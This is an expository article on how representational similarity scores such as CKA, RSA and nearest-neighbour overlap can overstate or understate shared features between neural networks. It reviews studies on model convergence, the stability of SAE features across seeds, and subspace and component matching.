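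In one experiment, researchers stitched an image classifier to itself with a linear map that initially changed nothing, so CKA was 1 and accuracy matched the original network's. They then trained only this map, with one loss term that penalised high CKA and another that preserved performance. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. That CKA was lower than the 0.92 average for stitched pairs of networks with the same kind of architecture trained from different seeds, even though this experiment compared a network with itself.

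CKA can fall even without a penalty. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained a map between two different networks to improve the combined network's performance, CKA decreased as performance rose. The later layers depend on some directions much more than others, and the variance along a direction poorly predicts how much they depend on it.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained several models in turn and tried to make them learn different features by penalising each one's CKA with the earlier models at chosen layers. To check whether the models differed, he also calculated CKA between their gradients, which show how the activations would have to change to improve each model's predictions.

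For image classifiers, the penalty lowered CKA between the models' activations and between their gradients. A simple classifier that used the models' combined activations to sort images from a different dataset was 35.7 percent accurate, up from 29.8 percent without the penalty. For language models, the penalty lowered CKA between the activations, but the gradients remained as similar as before. The models' combined prediction error on text from a different source was 7.69, compared with 7.68 without the penalty. Yunis concludes that the language models had satisfied the penalty without meaningfully changing their predictions. The low CKA in this case is poor evidence that the models use different features, although similar gradients don't prove that they use the same ones.

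## When whole-layer scores overstate shared features

Two layers can get an almost perfect score and have very little in common. Suppose each layer represents 51 features along perpendicular directions. One feature is the same in both layers and has a variance of 100. The other 50 have a variance of 1 each and are unrelated to anything in the other layer. CKA weights each direction by its variance, so the score is

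$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100 \times 100}{100^2 + 50 \times 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}050} \approx 0.995$$

If all 51 features had the same variance, CKA would be 1/51, or about 0.02. The layers share one feature in 51 in both cases.

| Score | Shared feature has variance 100 | All variances equal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| Linear regression $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.02 | 0.02 |

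The shared feature accounts for two thirds of each layer's variance, so $R^2$ is 0.67. CKA is higher because it squares the variances, and the shared feature accounts for 99.5 percent of the squared total.

This weighting is useful for testing whether two layers arrange most inputs in roughly the same way, because low-variance directions can be mostly noise. But it is misleading for estimating how many features two networks share, because a feature's variance depends partly on how common it is. If a feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, its variance is 0.25 when it occurs in half of the inputs and about 0.001 when it occurs in one input in a thousand. CKA multiplies the variances from the two layers, so the common feature counts about 63,000 times as much as the rare one. Two language models could share a feature for "this text is computer code", differ on thousands of rarer concepts,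 and still get a high score on a mixture of code and prose.

### A few inputs with very large activations

A single input can produce a dominant direction. Suppose two layers each have 50 neurons, all unrelated to one another and with variance 1 over 1,000 inputs, so a typical response has a length of about 7. Each layer also has one more neuron, which is silent except on one picture, the same picture for both layers, where its activation is 316. That neuron has a variance of about 100, and CKA is again about 0.995, even though the layers share only their unusual response to that picture.

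Something similar happens in real image classifiers that are large relative to their training set, where long runs of consecutive layers have very high CKA with one another. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small group of images with far larger activations than the rest. The images all had blue backgrounds for one network, and white backgrounds for another with the same architecture but a different model seed. A plain blue square activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white square had much less effect.

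Nguyen and colleagues then removed the 10 percent of images that contributed most to the dominant direction and recalculated CKA. The blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1 percent of the images was enough.

These blocks occur within a single network. Between networks with different model seeds, the same layers had low CKA because one network reacted mainly to blue and the other to white. A dominant property therefore raises the score if both layers have it and lowers the score if they don't, and either way the score is weak evidence about the other features. Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the blocks by penalising any layer whose first principal direction held more than 20 percent of the variance. Accuracy didn't fall, and separately trained networks became more similar.

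Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* that CKA can sometimes change a lot while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same, as Csiszárik and colleagues also showed. A simple precaution against dominant inputs is to recalculate the score without the most extreme ones. If removing 1 percent of the probe set makes the score collapse, it mostly reflected those inputs.

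### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

Even completely unrelated layers get a CKA above zero, and the score can be high if the probe set is small. For two layers of $d$ independent neurons with equal variance and a probe set of $n$ inputs, the expected score is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

| Neurons in each layer | Inputs | CKA of unrelated layers |
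|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 0.95 |

This happens because CKA compares two tables whose diagonals contain each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive, so the diagonals agree even if the layers have nothing in common. In a wide layer, unrelated responses are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries are close to zero and the diagonal accounts for most of the score. Real layers vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so their baseline is usually lower than the table suggests.

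A corrected estimator leaves out the diagonals. Nguyen and colleagues used one in their earlier study, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), partly because it let them process a large probe set in small batches without changing the expected result. In 2024, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe proposed a corrected CKA for comparing brains and artificial networks. Their correction accounts for having few inputs, whereas the one by Chun and colleagues accounts for having few recorded neurons.

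Larger probe sets also help. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested sets with 1 to 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Scores from linear CKA and most RBF versions settled at about 10,000 images, but an RBF version that gives most weight to close pairs needed 30,000.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a null baseline that works for any whole-layer score. They shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that each input in one layer is paired with a random input in the other, and recalculate the score. After 200 shuffles, they take a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated layers would exceed at most 5 percent of the time, and rescale the observed score $s$:

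$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the observed CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. On artificial data with nothing shared, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width tested. For CKA, the results also closely matched those from Murphy and colleagues' correction.

Searching for the best-matching layers also biases the score upward. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Calibrating each pair separately doesn't correct this, so Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, repeat the whole search, and compare the highest observed score with the highest score from each shuffle.

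### Similarity already present in the inputs

Comparing a score with a shuffled baseline doesn't correct for similarity that both layers get from the inputs. Two photographs of snow have similar pixels, so almost any network will respond to them in similar ways, whether or not it has learned to recognise snow. Suppose the distances between inputs in each layer have a correlation of 0.8 with the distances between the raw images, and the layers are otherwise unrelated. RSA would give them a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Shuffling breaks the pairing between inputs, so the baseline would be near zero and the whole 0.64 would count as real agreement.

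*Deconfounded Representation Similarity* addresses this by using regression to predict each layer's table of similarities from the similarities between the inputs, then comparing only what the prediction misses. In the example, the score would fall to zero. But the adjustment can also remove part of a feature that two networks share, such as brightness, if both have learned to detect it and it accounts for much of the similarity between the raw images.

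Untrained models offer another comparison, because any similarity between them must come from the inputs and the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and common misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions of the same models with random weights averaged 0.864.

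The small probe set may have inflated both figures, and not necessarily by the same amount. But nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the random models, at 0.592 against 0.435 for the trained ones. Chance would give less than 0.01, so having too few inputs can't fully explain the agreement between random models. Training seems to have made these models less alike overall. They may still have learned the same concepts, but a CKA of 0.6 between two language models isn't by itself evidence that they did.

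### Picking a known model out of six

In neuroscience, researchers often use these scores to choose between models of a brain area. Nobody knows which model is right, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They tested whether CKA and linear regression could pick out that design from six candidates. These were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches without convolution or attention.

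The correct candidate usually had the same architecture and training data as the target but a different model seed. For MLP-Mixer, it was an exact copy of the target. The probe set had 3,200 images of synthetic objects. Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer to imitate the limits of brain recordings.

CKA ranked the correct architecture first for the targets tested, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high, even when the correct candidate was an exact copy of the target. Linear regression scored a wrong architecture highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, it matched some layers of ResNet18 best with CORnet-S, which would have led a researcher to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none.

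Han and colleagues use an index to measure how clearly a score separates the right candidate from the others. They subtract the wrong candidates' average score from the right candidate's score, then divide by the sum of the two. If the right candidate scores 0.9 and the others average 0.8, the index is only 0.06. The index varied considerably with the type of images in the probe set, so a poor choice of images could make different models look alike.

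Some of the near-ties could come from using uncorrected CKA with only about as many probe inputs as sampled neurons. But different architectures trained on the same photographs may also learn many of the same features, so a near-tie is not necessarily wrong about shared features. Still, it shows that a high score is poor evidence that two networks work in the same way.

### Whether models are converging

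*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on whole-layer scores. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images or text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

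Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. They also gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text arranged the captions more like the vision models arranged the photographs.

They measured this with nearest-neighbour overlap. In their first attempts, CKA had shown only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it compares all pairs of inputs, and it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how different an orange is from Bill Gates. They also tested CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

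Relying on neighbour overlap weakens the evidence that models converge to a common representation. Shi and colleagues point out that such convergence would require models to match on the strongest criteria of similarity, and neighbour overlap is one of the weakest. Two models can give every input the same ten nearest neighbours but differ in most other distances between inputs.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption comparison using their shuffled baseline, with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability before and after calibration.

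| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remains after calibration because its baseline depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the layer. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers overlap by about 0.01. CKA's baseline rises with width, and more capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, so uncalibrated CKA can rise with capability even if the models aren't becoming more alike. An RBF version of CKA that gives more weight to close pairs showed no agreement after calibration. The models therefore seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of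 convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

They conclude that the apparent convergence in CKA "largely disappears", but a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. Their test also has limited power for the widest models, whose layers had up to eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. At that ratio, unrelated layers would have a CKA of about 0.89 if all neurons had equal variance, which leaves little room to detect real agreement. Using more inputs would lower this baseline and make the absence of a trend more convincing.

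### Why neighbours can agree when distances don't

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation based on shared features. They assume that each input has a small set of attributes, which is the same for every model. Each model represents the input as a sum of the attributes' directions, weighted by that model's own strengths, plus some error. The similarity between two inputs then comes mainly from the attributes they share, with smaller contributions from overlapping directions and error.

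They prove that if the overlaps and errors are small enough, inputs with many attributes in common lie close together in every such model. Other distances can still differ because an attribute may be stronger in one model than in another. For example, two models might both represent a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge by the attributes "bridge" and "tourist attraction". Other famous bridges would be its neighbours in both, but its distance from a museum would depend on how strong "tourist attraction" is in each model. If this account is right, the missing trend in calibrated CKA doesn't count against shared features.

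Bangachev and colleagues tested their account by training SAEs on a range of vision and text models. The SAE activations often agreed more closely between the two kinds of model than the original activations did. This is only indirect evidence that neighbour overlap reflects shared features, because they compared whole sets of SAE activations rather than individual features.

They also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation for the effect of width. Across 30 models, SAE directions overlapped less in wider layers, which would make the arrangement of inputs depend more on shared attributes. The layers' responses did not become closer to perpendicular, which they would have if widening a layer only made it more like random noise. This is a reasonable objection to explaining the trend with random matrices, but Gröger and colleagues calculated their baselines by shuffling real activations.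 A genuine improvement should still exceed those baselines, at least with enough inputs to detect it.

Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on the neighbours of common English words than on those of rare ones. Testing only common words would therefore overstate how similar the models are on rarer words.

Neighbour overlap can also overstate shared features when two models group the same inputs by different features. One vision model might place photographs of dogs close together because of their ears and fur, and another because most of them were taken on grass. The photographs would have largely the same neighbours in both models.

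### Comparing maps of behaviours

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), the same three researchers who recalibrated the convergence claim compared how 14 language models arrange 75 behaviours relative to one another. The behaviours include answering in French, using a particular format and adopting a persona. The researchers trained each model to produce each behaviour by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the model's activations on every input. The rows of the tables are therefore behaviours, not inputs, and the comparison doesn't directly measure how the models represent individual texts.

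Among the 91 pairs of models, RSA rose with capability (rank correlation 0.68), as did nearest-neighbour overlap (0.40), but CKA did not. RSA averaged 0.64 for models from different families, and every pair scored higher than its shuffled baseline.

This complicates the idea that only local agreement grows with capability, because RSA uses all pairs of behaviours, not just the closest ones. The version here compares the rank order of angles, so vector length has no effect. CKA does depend on length, and a few behaviours with long vectors could dominate it. CKA also has a high baseline with only 75 rows and thousands of neurons. The lack of a trend in CKA is therefore weak evidence that the maps aren't becoming more alike.

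### Similar representations and different reasoning

Usama and Chang asked whether models with similar representations also reason in similar ways. They divided each of their 14 models at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models fell from 0.875 before this point to 0.274 after it, and 89 of the 91 pairs fell by more than 0.40. They conclude that language models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

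The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed a similar difference. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

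The absolute CKA values are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang used the uncorrected formula on only 201 hard and 224 easy problems, far fewer than the models have neurons. They also report a CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved, but with five inputs and thousands of neurons, even unrelated layers could score close to 1. The difference between hard and easy problems is probably real, though, because neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.645 to 0.584, and chance overlap was only about 0.02 in both groups.

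The drop after the decision point can't come from a change in the probe set, since the problems are the same before and after it. But in a separate comparison by depth, Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision point.

If the drop is real, the later layers could contain different features or the same features with different variances, and CKA can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, just before a model writes an answer, most of the variance in its activations might encode the next token. Activations would then differ between models with different tokenizers, even if they encoded the same conclusion.

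Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about correctness and whether they use it. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether it answered correctly. Applied to another model, the classifier was 66 percent accurate, only slightly better than the 62.9 percent expected from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all models solved, and 5.5 percent on the 224 easier problems.

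These results suggest that the models share a little information about whether they will be right but mostly don't depend on it to choose an answer. The directions had little effect in any of the models tested, so this isn't evidence that the models use a shared feature differently. The information may also have little to do with reasoning, since a classifier could predict success from the length or subject of a problem.

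The study therefore doesn't establish that the models have unshared features, or that they use shared ones differently. To decide between the two, researchers would need to match features in the later layers and then switch them off. The matched features of Pythia and Mamba still need to be tested by switching them off too.

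## Comparing groups of features and subspaces

Two layers can get a high whole-layer score while few of their units match, and both results can be right. This happens when a group of units in one layer carries the same information as a group in the other but divides it differently among its units. Li and colleagues suspected in 2015 that this happens in the early layers of image networks, and comparing groups of units tests for it directly.

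Suppose that an SAE has three decoder directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second SAE, trained on the same layer from a different SAE seed, has these three:

$$b_1 = \tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac13(-1,2,2), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac13(2,-1,2)$$

All six directions have length 1, and the three in each SAE are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between a direction in one SAE and a direction in the other is always 0.67 or −0.33, so no pair reaches the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose use. Yet each direction in the first SAE is an exact combination of the second SAE's directions. For example,

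$$(1,0,0) = \tfrac23 b_1 - \tfrac13 b_2 + \tfrac23 b_3$$

The two groups therefore span the same subspace (the set of all weighted combinations of their features), even though no feature in one group matches a feature in the other. The same thing happened with neurons in the earlier case of a rotated layer, where CKA was 1 although no neuron had a copy.

Agreement between subspaces is weak evidence of shared concepts if the subspaces fill most of the layer. Any three independent directions span the whole of a three-dimensional layer, for example, so any two such sets agree fully. But a random three-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional layer contains on average only 3/768, or 0.4 percent, of a direction's squared length, so full agreement would be very unlikely by chance.

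Two dictionaries that span the same subspace also may not contain the same features. The combination above needs a negative weight on $b_2$, but SAE activations can't be negative. If only the first SAE's first feature is present, the second SAE's best reconstruction activates $b_1$ and $b_3$ at 0.67 each, which misses a ninth of the feature's squared length.

### How often each SAE feature recurs

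Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of a single GPT-2 model, with the same billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the SAEs' initial weights. They then took one SAE as a reference and checked whether each of its features had a partner in each of the other 95, meaning a feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The reappearance probability of feature $i$ is the share of SAEs with a partner:

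$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's direction in the reference SAE, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in SAE $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a partner in 57 of the 95 SAEs has a probability of 0.6.

The average was about 0.75. Two of these SAEs would therefore share about three quarters of their features by this rule, which is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. But a comparison of only two SAEs can't show whether every feature has a 75 percent chance of recurring, or whether three quarters of them always recur and the rest never do. With 96 SAEs, most features turned out to be near one extreme or the other. About 52 percent were stable, with a partner in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, and about 10 percent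 were unstable, with a partner in at most four. (Gerasimov and colleagues also give figures of 45 and 8 percent for the same settings, so these shares are approximate.)

Unstable features mostly concern spelling. A language model used the word "substring" in its descriptions of 39 percent of the unstable features and 11 percent of the stable ones. It used "phrase" for 4 percent of the unstable features and 32 percent of the stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", and one stable feature responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

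Training the SAE on more data reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 percent as the data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. A ReLU SAE with about as many active entries had only 0.3 percent unstable features, but its reconstructions explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable.

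Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Language models could still describe many of the features well, as Heap and colleagues found, but few features recurred across SAE seeds. Recurrence therefore distinguishes trained from untrained models in a case where description quality doesn't.

### Removing stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much stable and unstable features matter by setting some of each to zero in separate tests and rebuilding GPT-2's activations from the rest. They measured how much less variance the SAE explained and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the rebuilt activations. Removing stable features did far more damage by both measures, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones.

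Activation frequency doesn't explain the difference, because stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones (0.44 versus 0.18 percent of tokens). Activation strength may explain part of it, since more of the stable features have very large activations. The test also averages over all text, so it could miss a large effect on the few tokens that an unstable feature responds to.

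The unstable features are probably not just noise, however. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across a collection of SAEs. After brief training on about two million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the training moved some of its features towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

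### A subspace that recurs when its features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues next measured how many dimensions each set of features occupies. They arranged the decoder directions of a set in a matrix and calculated its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main directions. The effective rank is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

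This measure is 1 if all the features point the same way and 768 if they spread evenly over all of GPT-2's dimensions. The table compares sets with equal numbers of features.

| Reappearance probability | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 451 | 0.587 |
| At most 0.05 | 498 | 0.649 |
| At least 0.95 | 621 | 0.808 |
| At least 0.99 | 617 | 0.804 |

The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but 450 to 500 dimensions is still more than half of the layer.

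The researchers then tested whether unstable features from different SAEs occupy the same dimensions. They took the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in SAE $a$ and calculated how much of the unstable features in SAE $s$ lies in the subspace they span:

$$\frac{\lVert P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}$$

The columns of $X^{(s)}$ are the decoder directions in $s$, and $P_r^{(a)}$ projects each one onto the subspace from $a$. For the two dictionaries of three directions, this score is 1 with $r = 3$. For GPT-2, a subspace from one SAE captured the unstable features of another almost as well as it captured its own. A random subspace would capture $r/768$ on average, which is half at $r = 384$, so the agreement is impressive only when $r$ is small.

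A second test gives better evidence that the unstable features occupy their own region. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify one SAE's unstable features from their decoder directions, and it did almost as well when applied to another SAE. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed features and false alarms, was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labeling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2.

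To show how such a region could arise, the researchers created artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. The first 80 features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so each SAE can learn a different set.

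This can't be the whole explanation, even in the artificial case. If every SAE had learned 20 directions spread around the plane, nearly every direction would have had a partner within 45 degrees (a cosine of about 0.7) in any other SAE. The SAEs must have learned only a few directions in the plane, or directions that point partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the learned subspaces agreed across seeds more than random ones would, but they don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

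All of these experiments on GPT-2 vary the SAE's seed, not the model's. They therefore don't directly show that two separately trained models also share subspaces in which their SAE features don't match, though this is a reasonable inference. If it is correct, some of the unmatched features of Pythia and Mamba may divide the same information differently. A direct test would have to fit a map between the two models' coordinates, compare the unstable groups after mapping, and repeat this with several SAE seeds for each model.

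### Matching groups of neurons

An earlier study did vary the model's seed, but it compared neurons. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for matching groups of neurons. A group of neurons $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in another if combinations of $Y$ can reproduce every neuron in $X$ closely enough, and the reverse:

$$\mathrm{dist}(z_x, \mathrm{span}(z_Y)) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{dist}(z_y, \mathrm{span}(z_X)) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_y\rVert$$

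Here $z_x$ and $z_y$ are single neurons' columns in the activation matrices, and $\epsilon$ sets the allowed error. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, up to a quarter of a column's squared length may remain unexplained. Any combination is allowed for the same reason as in SVCCA, which is that the next layer's weights can undo a linear change.

The union of two matches is also a match, so any two layers have a single largest one. To find it, Wang, Hu and colleagues start with all the neurons in both layers, remove every neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce, and repeat until nothing changes. They define the layers' similarity as the share of neurons left. The algorithm can also find matches that don't break down into smaller ones. If many of these paired a single neuron with another, that would mean the networks have the same neurons, while large matches would mean that the neurons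 correspond only as groups.

Wang, Hu and colleagues compared VGG and ResNet image classifiers, training five networks from different seeds for each experiment. In most convolutional layers, the largest match contained few neurons, and in deep networks it contained almost none. Layers near the input and output sometimes matched better, but even there, few small groups of neurons matched. The researchers attribute the similarity near the input to the shared images and the small number of dimensions in early layers, and the similarity near the output to both networks giving mostly correct answers.

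They were unsure whether the networks had learned different things or their measure was poor. Kornblith and colleagues' later results with CKA suggest that the measure was at least partly responsible. To see how, suppose two layers each have 100 neurons. One pattern, shared by both layers, accounts for 60 percent of every neuron's variance, and the other 40 percent is unique to that neuron. On a large probe set, CKA is 0.98 because the shared pattern dominates both layers. But no combination of neurons in one layer can reproduce more than 60 percent of the variance of a neuron in the other. Setting $\epsilon = 0.5$ requires 75 percent, so the algorithm removes every neuron and the similarity is zero.

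The strictness also compounds, because each neuron the algorithm removes leaves fewer neurons to match those in the other layer, so more may have to be removed in the next round. The researchers also mostly recorded activations after ReLU, which can destroy a linear relationship that held before it. The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that the networks don't divide their activity into the same groups of neurons, but poor evidence that they share no concepts.

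Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, also criticised the measure, but less convincingly. He describes two small networks that he says have identical outputs, although their hidden layers span different subspaces. With the weights he gives, however, the input (1, 1) produces (0, 0) in one network and (1, 1) in the other. He also proposes treating subspaces as the same if they are isomorphic, but any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, even if their neurons are unrelated. He is still right that networks with identical outputs can have different subspaces, because adding a neuron with outgoing weights of zero can change a layer's subspace without changing any output.

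### Dimensions that many vision networks share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, avoided the problem of mixed neurons by comparing principal components, the patterns of activity along a layer's principal directions. For each component $d$ in one network, they tried to predict its response to 872 photographs from the activations of each of $m$ other networks. The component's universality is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses:

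$$U_d = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

In the example with 100 neurons, the first component captures nearly all of the shared pattern and would have a universality of about 0.99. The other 99 components would score about zero. So one component in 100 is shared, while CKA is 0.98 and no neuron belongs to a match.

Results were similar in real networks. Chen and Bonner analysed more than 200,000 components in three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their model seeds, 19 with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks. In every set, most components had universality scores near zero and a small share had very high scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that networks differ in much of their detail, but their method missed the shared part that Chen and Bonner found.

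The shared part disproportionately affected a whole-layer score. Chen and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with brain activity in people who had viewed the same photographs. They then repeated the comparison using only each network's ten or five most universal components. The trained networks' scores hardly fell, and on average they rose slightly. RSA therefore gave almost the same result for five dimensions as for the full layer, so it could not show whether the other dimensions matched anything in the brain.

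Untrained networks also shared components, but these mainly tracked simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. In trained networks, the most universal components of a late layer grouped photographs by content, such as people, food or animals. Distances between images along the 100 most universal components correlated at 0.37 with distances between descriptions of the images. For the 100 least universal components, the correlation was zero.

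The share of components that are universal doesn't measure the share of concepts that are universal, because a concept can spread over several principal components and one component can mix many concepts. Universal components also tend to have high variance. Low-variance components may be harder to predict from only 872 photographs, even if the other network represents the same information. Chen and Bonner suggest that a sparse set of directions, such as an SAE's, might reveal more similarities between networks.

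*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses a different method to compare 162 models. It splits each model's representation into dimensions that can't be negative and are easier to interpret. The paper reports that many dimensions recur across models, and these mostly distinguish kinds of object. The dimensions specific to one model relate more to simple visual properties, but they contribute just as much to how that model arranges its inputs. Five dimensions may therefore reproduce a network's similarity to the brain without adequately describing the network.

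### Following one concept at a time

A group comparison can show that two models share a subspace, but it may not show which concept is missing from one of them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, extract visual concepts from each model and score each concept separately against the other model. To test this method, they added a pink square to training images so that one model would learn to use it, while for another model the square was only noise. The second model's similarity was close to zero for the pink-square concept but high for two other concepts they examined.

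A whole-layer score could easily miss this difference. Suppose the first model represents ten concepts along perpendicular directions with equal variance, and the second represents nine of them in the same way. Their CKA is 0.95 whichever concept is missing. The experiment is a good check because the right answer was known in advance, but real models may differ in ways that are harder to separate into single concepts.

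In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compared CKA directly with single features. They trained one small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and trained SAEs on its 12 layers at many points during that training. To follow a feature, they looked for activations elsewhere that ranked the same 50,000 test images in a similar order. They applied the original SAE at the new point, also found the best-matching feature in an SAE trained there, and used whichever scored better.

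CKA between layer 8 after the first epoch and every other layer and epoch showed only a general trend, while individual features from that layer followed quite different paths. Across the whole experiment, some features stayed near one layer, some spread over many layers, and some moved, becoming easiest to detect in a different layer. Most moves were towards earlier layers and happened early in training, with an average shift of up to about 2.5 layers.

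The evidence comes from different stages of one model, so it doesn't show how many features separately trained models share. The method can also draw a path for a feature that has no good match anywhere. Järve and colleagues count a feature as present wherever its similarity is more than half of the highest value it reaches outside the starting point. If that highest value is only 0.1, a similarity of 0.06 is enough. They also note that stronger claims would need several seeds, since when a feature seems to vanish, the next SAE may only have divided it up differently.
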